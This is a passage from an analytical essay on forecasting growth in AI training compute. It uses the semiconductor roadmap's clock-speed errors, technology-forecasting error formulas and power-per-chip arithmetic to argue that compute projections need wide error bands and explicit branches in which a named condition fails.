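| Epoch's 2024 study of scaling | Runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations feasible by 2030 | Smooth up to a ceiling | Power and chip supply |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts in 2030 | Smooth | Past trend |
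| Dean | Leading company 3.4 times a year to 2027 | Smooth, then slower | Packaging and memory, later wafers |
| Epoch AI, on model counts | Three investment cases to 2030 | Branching | Uncertain spending |
| Europe 2031 | Growth falls to 1.25 times a year by 2031 | Slowing | EUV lithography |
| Epoch AI, on frontier labs | About 4 times a year until labs' shares run out | Capped | World chip supply, size of the economy |
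| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Hardware gains of at most 100 times in 15 years | Capped | Transistor physics |

Apart from Epoch's extrapolated baselines, nearly all of these works predict that growth will eventually slow. They differ on when it will slow and which factor will limit it first.

### Company plans as inputs

Near-term forecasts rely heavily on companies' stated construction plans, which are targets, like the figures in the roadmap's tables. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold each year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

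These plans are more credible for 2027 than for 2030. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch's dashboard, so outsiders can already see much of the capacity due in 2027, while construction may not have started on capacity planned for 2030.

The company using a data centre's compute can change even after the data centre is built. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, and in 2025 Dean assumed that xAI would still be using all its own chips in 2027. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, to its competitor Anthropic. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal did not change the world's supply of compute, but a forecast of xAI's training runs based on the chips it owned would have been wrong.

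xAI did carry out its plan to expand. In May 2026 it was aiming for the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s at Colossus 2, and by November Epoch put the site at 1.5 million. Neither case says much about how often companies miss their targets, which would take a list of all the plans, including the ones that companies quietly dropped.

### A slowdown in price-performance, worked through

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, with price-performance contributing 1.49. Then price-performance growth drops to 6 percent a year and stays there for four years, while spending keeps growing as before. The 6 percent is the rate that Epoch AI measured up to mid-2024. Total growth falls to

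$$5 \times \frac{1.06}{1.49} = 3.56$$

times a year. After four years, training compute has grown 160-fold instead of 625-fold, so it is 3.9 times lower than it would have been.

That sounds like a lot, but at fivefold growth a factor of 3.9 is only ten months' worth. In general, if price-performance growth falls from *p* to *p′* for *n* years, and *G* is the total growth before the slowdown, the delay in years is

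$$\text{delay} = n\,\frac{\ln(p/p')}{\ln G}$$

Starting from the longer-run rate of 1.35 instead of 1.49, compute ends up 2.6 times lower and the delay is about seven months.

The result depends heavily on *G*. If spending stops growing, price-performance becomes the whole of growth, apart from whatever utilisation can still add. The same slowdown then costs more than three years:

| Growth in spending | Total growth before and after the slowdown | Compute after four years, without and with it | Delay |
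|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36 times a year | 5 → 3.56 times a year | 625 → 160 times | 10 months |
| 1.7 times a year | 2.53 → 1.80 times a year | 41 → 11 times | 1.5 years |
| None | 1.49 → 1.06 times a year | 4.9 → 1.3 times | 3.4 years |

The middle row assumes that investment grows about 70 percent a year, as it has at the largest cloud companies. With price-performance growing at 49 percent, total growth is 2.5 times a year, the same as the measured growth in AI chip sales. This row is probably the best guide to growth once leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

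Compute ends up 3.9 times lower in every row. When spending grows rapidly, a hardware slowdown is less noticeable because developers can soon make up the lost compute by spending more. With flat budgets, a developer who needs ten times as much compute waits just under six years if compute per dollar grows 49 percent a year, and almost 40 years if it grows 6 percent.

The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they aren't entirely. If chips stopped improving, developers might buy more of them, or investors might lose interest. Better chips also account for part of the growth in the supply of compute, so a slowdown in chip design would lower the limit on how much compute money can buy. Longer training runs would offset a little of the loss. If hardware improved by 6 percent a year instead of 35, the formula for the best training length would give 10.4 months instead of 8.6.

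Slower compute growth may also delay AI capabilities by longer than it delays compute, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this effect for the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They apply OpenAI's projections of its compute spending and find substantial delays in some cases.

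Their evidence is limited. They tested one prediction of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found the roughly straight-line relationship it predicts between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon. Their assumptions also rule out a possibility some scenarios depend on, which is that AI systems improve their own software fast enough to do without more compute.

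If the model is right and spending stays flat, each doubling of the time horizon would take about four times as long as it does when compute grows fivefold a year, assuming price-performance improves by 49 percent a year. If price-performance improves by 6 percent a year, each doubling would take nearly 28 times as long.

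## Does the precedent carry over to AI compute?

The roadmap record seems to support an argument about AI compute that runs as follows:

1. The ITRS was about as well informed as a hardware forecast can be.
2. It projected fast growth in clock speed for years after the physical condition for that growth had failed, although engineers had documented the condition.
3. Projections of AI compute also depend on conditions that can fail.
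4. A smooth curve for AI compute therefore deserves wide error bands, and at least one branch in which a named condition fails.

The premises mostly hold, but they support a milder conclusion than the errors in clock-speed forecasts suggest. Most growth in AI compute comes from spending, which has little in common with clock speed. People who predicted the end of hardware trends also have a poor record.

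### What the insiders knew

More than 800 specialists worked on the 2001 edition, and anyone who multiplied four rows of its tables could see that its processors would need several times the permitted power. Senior people at Intel had said much the same before it came out. In a late-1990s interview with Scientific American, Gordon Moore estimated that two generations of bigger, faster chips would raise power "something like 40-fold" if designers did nothing else. Designers had coped so far by lowering the voltage, he added, "but you can only go so far on that". Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) recounts that in 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

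So the premises about information and documentation are sound, but it is less clear that being well informed makes a forecast better. Moore's 1975 calculation implied an immediate slowdown, but he delayed the slowdown by five years in his forecast because he knew that Intel had two larger charge-coupled memories coming. Those memories never reached the market. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) blamed "too much information" for the mistake. Forecasters who use AI companies' construction plans in their models risk making the same mistake.

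### If the figures were only targets

One could object that the roadmap's clock figures were never forecasts. The committee called its tables a challenge, and the processor group kept some growth in its 2007 model for the sake of research. If engineers saw the problem and published ambitious numbers anyway, we can't use the missed numbers to judge how well engineers can foresee a break in the trend.

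The objection is right about the engineers. The episode is weak evidence that breaks are unforeseeable, but much better evidence that a published curve can stay too high for years while people in the industry know better. Scenario writers mostly see the published curve, so the lesson for them is to find out what an industry figure was meant to achieve before extending it. The objection also doesn't apply to Patrick Gelsinger's figure of 30 GHz by 2010, which he presented as a plain prediction.

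### If the total kept growing anyway

Clock speed is only one component of computing performance. AI scenarios usually depend on an aggregate measure, such as computation per dollar, which kept growing after 2004 because designers found other ways to use transistors. On this view, the episode supports extrapolating smooth aggregate trends. A forecaster in 2001 who ignored clock speed and extrapolated price-performance would have done well.

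This is the strongest objection to the argument. It shows that the failure of a physical condition doesn't imply that growth in compute will stop. But growth continued only for some users and on some measures. Serial programs gained very little. Computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, but after 2000 they doubled about every 2.6 years. Over a decade, that is a 14-fold gain instead of an 83-fold one. Some of the substitutes, such as narrower number formats, will also run out.

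After Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, energy efficiency grew 31 percent a year instead of 56, and by most estimates price-performance slowed by less than that. A failure branch modelled on that period would therefore cut the growth rate of price-performance by up to about half. A branch in which price-performance stops improving would need a further reason, such as a lack of substitutes.

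### One case against dozens of technologies

The end of Dennard scaling is a single case, and people remember it because the error was so large. It is fairer to look at how well extrapolation has worked across many technologies, including those where nothing dramatic happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a rule only to the data before it, and comparing the rule's forecasts with what came next. The rules included a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

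Five of the rules produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. The square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. This means a typical ten-year forecast missed by a factor of about 1.5 and a 20-year forecast by about 3. The roadmap's worst clock-speed forecasts were unusually bad by that standard, missing by a factor of four or more after nine years.

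Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's law. This matters for AI chips because production is growing so fast that a forecaster might expect the experience gained to keep lowering costs. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also finds only a small advantage for Wright's law. In the great majority of cases, the two rules err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

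### The error formula, applied to AI chips

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bands should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, *K* their standard deviation and *τ* the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

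$$K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The *τ* in the bracket comes from future shocks. The *τ²/m* comes from error in measuring the past trend, which grows with every year the forecaster extends that trend. The fraction in front accounts for *K* being an estimate.

They tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. With *θ* for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and *A* for the bracket in the first formula, the squared scale of the error becomes

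$$K^2\,\frac{\left[(1+\theta)^2 - 2\theta/m\right]A - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}$$

A value of 0.63 for *θ* matched the observed errors well.

Price-performance is the inverse of the cost of a unit of computation, so the same formula applies. Take Epoch AI's longer-run growth rate of 35 percent a year, and assume 15 years of data behind it. For *K*, there is a useful regularity in Farmer and Lafond's data: technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Their fitted line gives about 0.25 for this growth rate, close to the 0.24 they measured for transistors and below the 0.38 for memory chips. The results are:

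| Years ahead | Central forecast of price-performance | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 times | 0.9 to 2.1 times |
| 5 | 4.5 times | 1.0 to 20 times |
| 10 | 20 times | 1.9 to 220 times |
| 15 | 90 times | 3.6 to 2,300 times |

After ten years, the range runs from less than a 2-fold gain to more than a 200-fold gain. A decade at 6 percent a year, the slow rate Epoch measured up to mid-2024, would give a 1.8-fold gain, just below the bottom of the range. The simpler formula, without carry-over between years, gives a narrower range of 3.4-fold to 120-fold.

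The more recent rate of 49 percent a year covers only 2023 to 2025, which gives at most three yearly changes. When *m* is 3, the denominator of the fraction in the first formula is zero and the expected squared error is infinite, so this method can't put a useful limit on a ten-year forecast with so little data.

These bands may still be somewhat too narrow. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Only four of the remaining 53 were hardware and most were chemicals, so the volatility used for AI chips comes from a line fitted mainly to products whose costs fell slowly.

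### Why a random walk has no place for a physical break

In 2004, the same method would have given a central forecast of a 32-fold increase in clock speed over the next ten years, because clock speeds had been doubling every two years for about 12 years. Assuming the same relation between growth and volatility, the chance of no increase at all would have been about 3 percent. Because the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there would also have been about a 3 percent chance of a more than thousandfold increase, to about 4,000 GHz or more.

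No engineer would have treated those two outcomes as equally likely. The roadmap's tables showed that power was about to limit clock speeds, which made flat clocks far more likely and a thousandfold rise practically impossible. The formula uses only the past series, so it cannot account for what is known about leakage.

A random walk also forecasts poorly after a break, because a shock changes the level of the series but not its expected growth rate. In 2008, after four flat years, the average over the latest 12 years would still have implied growth of 26 percent a year. The ITRS forecast had fallen to 8 percent by then.

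Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that they did not model this. They argue that their measured errors already include the breaks in their data, which have not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is a fair defence of the average width of the bands, but if someone has already identified a particular technology's limiting condition, a separate scenario branch works better than a wider band.

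### If money matters more than physics

Spending accounts for most of the recent growth in training compute. It has no calculable physical limit like the voltage limit on Dennard scaling, so the history of transistor scaling might seem to be about the wrong factor.

Progress in chips also depended on money, as Moore pointed out in 1995. A typical piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Chip revenue had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. If the trend continued, it would reach 1 percent around 2005, 10 percent around 2025 and 100 percent by the middle of the century. Moore said he would be surprised if the share went much above 1 percent, and concluded that progress would increasingly be limited by what the industry could afford.

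Revenue growth did slow. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* put the industry's worldwide revenue at about $250 billion a year in 2008, or roughly 0.4 percent of world output. This was well below the trend and far below Moore's ceiling, but transistors kept shrinking after revenue growth slowed. Moore's calculation based on a share of the economy gave him a sound upper limit on revenue but didn't show when growth would slow.

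AI spending grows much faster than chip revenue did. Chip revenue would have needed about 19 years to rise tenfold as a share of world output, whereas the cost of a training run rises tenfold in 22 months if it grows 3.5-fold a year. Lenders and shareholders can also stop that growth within a few months and later resume it, whereas the thermal energy of electrons sets a physical limit that nobody can switch on or off. So the premise that AI compute depends on fragile conditions is, if anything, stronger for spending than for hardware. But the roadmap record provides almost no evidence of how likely a funding failure is, so a scenario writer would do better to study past investment booms for that.

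### The walls that kept receding

Predictions of the end of Moore's law have mostly been wrong for decades. Many of them concerned optical lithography, whose demise SPIE calls "a perennial topic". Moore made some of these mistakes himself. Physics World quotes him as saying that he could see only a couple of generations ahead before some kind of wall, but that "those walls keep receding".

| When | Predicted limit | What happened |
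|---|---|---|
| 1977 and 1986 | Optical lithography is finished | Still the industry's method in 2014 |
| 1995 | Conventional optics cannot go beyond 0.18 micrometres | Manufacturers reached a half-pitch of 45 nanometres with 193-nanometre light |
| Before the late 1990s | Wafers will not grow beyond 200 millimetres | 300 millimetres became standard |
| Late 1990s | No agreed way past 100 nanometres | The industry passed it around 2005 |
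| About 2004 | The share of working chips will keep falling with each node | Manufacturers had good results at 28 nanometres |

Semiconductor Engineering collected the lithography and yield examples. Moore gave the 0.18-micrometre limit in his 1995 paper, where he recalled that he and others had once said the same about one micrometre. His argument about wafers was that a growing silicon crystal hangs from a small seed, which can bear only so much weight. Suppliers got around that limit, though he admitted he didn't know how. The alarm about 100 nanometres came from the roadmap's red cells, and MIT Technology Review's *chips go nano* repeated it for general readers with the phrase "after 2003-the deluge".

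Someone who took every such warning seriously would have forecast a break every few years and been wrong nearly every time. The threshold voltage was different because designers had almost nothing left to change, whereas in lithography they could change the light source, the fluid under the lens or the number of exposures. Dennard's leakage problem was physical, but that doesn't explain the difference, because tunnelling through the gate insulator was just as physical and a new material solved it.

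In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) draws a related distinction between loose and tight limits, and describes how engineers got around some of them. He adds that an emerging technology's difficulties may indicate limits nobody has identified yet. A list of known conditions will therefore always be incomplete.

The table makes the record of warnings look worse than it is, because people collect failed predictions for amusement and the table omits the correct warnings about power. But even if individual warnings do have a poor record, it can still be reasonable to expect some break. Suppose a compute forecast depends on four independent conditions, each with a one-in-five chance of failing within ten years. Anyone who predicts that a particular condition will fail will be wrong 80 percent of the time, yet the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>,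 or 59 percent. The one-in-five figure is illustrative, and the total would be lower if the conditions tended to fail together, but the calculation shows why a scenario can include a branch for a condition's failure without predicting that failure.

### Checks for a compute forecast

The roadmap's mistakes suggest four checks that an outsider can run on a compute forecast without inside knowledge.

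**Name the condition behind each factor.** The 2001 clock model contained one changing quantity, transistor delay, and no term for the falling voltage that shorter delays required. For AI compute, a first attempt looks like this:

| What the curve assumes | Condition behind it | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year | Investors and customers keep paying | Cheaper computation, but far more slowly |
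| Each chip gets 36 percent faster a year | Data centres can power and cool hotter chips | More chips |
| Operations per watt keep rising | New designs still lower the energy per operation | More electricity, narrower number formats |
| The world's stock of AI chips grows about threefold a year | Packaging, memory and wafers expand together | A larger share for the leading developers, for a few years |

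One way to test a forecast is to check whether a constraint that appears in one part is missing from another. This check would have caught the clock error in 2001, when a single chapter contained both the clock model and the warning about power.

Successive revisions in one direction may be a sign that a forecast needs further revision the same way. The roadmap cut its forecast of clock growth from 21 percent a year to 17, then 8, then 4. A forecaster who uses everything known at the time should revise upwards about as often as downwards. But three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Relying on this sign would have misled people about density, where contributors repeatedly moved dates earlier and settled on the faster cycle just as it ended.

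A forecast of a hardware limit needs to consider what could substitute for the limited technology, and for whom. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not do this in their 2011 dark-silicon forecast, which left out specialised circuits.

Power per chip is a good test case because it has risen from 300 to 1,400 watts in Nvidia's flagship chips since 2017. If speed keeps growing 36 percent a year and operations per watt grow 20 percent, a flagship chip in 2030 will draw about 2,600 watts. But operations per watt at 16 bits grew only about 8 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate the 2030 chip would draw about 4,400 watts.

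Epoch AI projects that a leading system in 2030 will have 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts, or 4,500 watts per chip including cooling, networking and other equipment. Chips drawing 2,600 watts would leave a reasonable 1,900 watts each for that other equipment, but chips drawing 4,400 watts would leave almost nothing. If chip speeds follow their trend, energy efficiency must therefore improve faster than it has since 2022 for the projection to be consistent. Part of the recent slow improvement in efficiency comes from Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic, so gains at 16 bits could recover.

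However, past power limits have been revised upward. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues fixed the power budget at 125 watts in 2011, and Sun and colleagues thought in 2019 that GPUs at around 300 watts were nearing the limits of cooling. Both figures proved much too low, which is a reason to be sceptical of current estimates of the ceiling.

Developers could also make up for slower chips fairly easily by using more of them. If cooling limits held chips at 1,400 watts while efficiency kept improving 20 percent a year, chips would get 20 percent faster each year instead of 36, and after five years a developer would need 1.9 times as many for the same computation. Total electricity use would not change. If the price of a chip stayed the same, growth in price-performance would fall from 49 to 31 percent a year. Training compute, which would otherwise grow fivefold a year, would be about five months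 behind after five years. The delay would be longer if suppliers could not package the extra chips or make enough stacked memory for them, the two bottlenecks in 2025.
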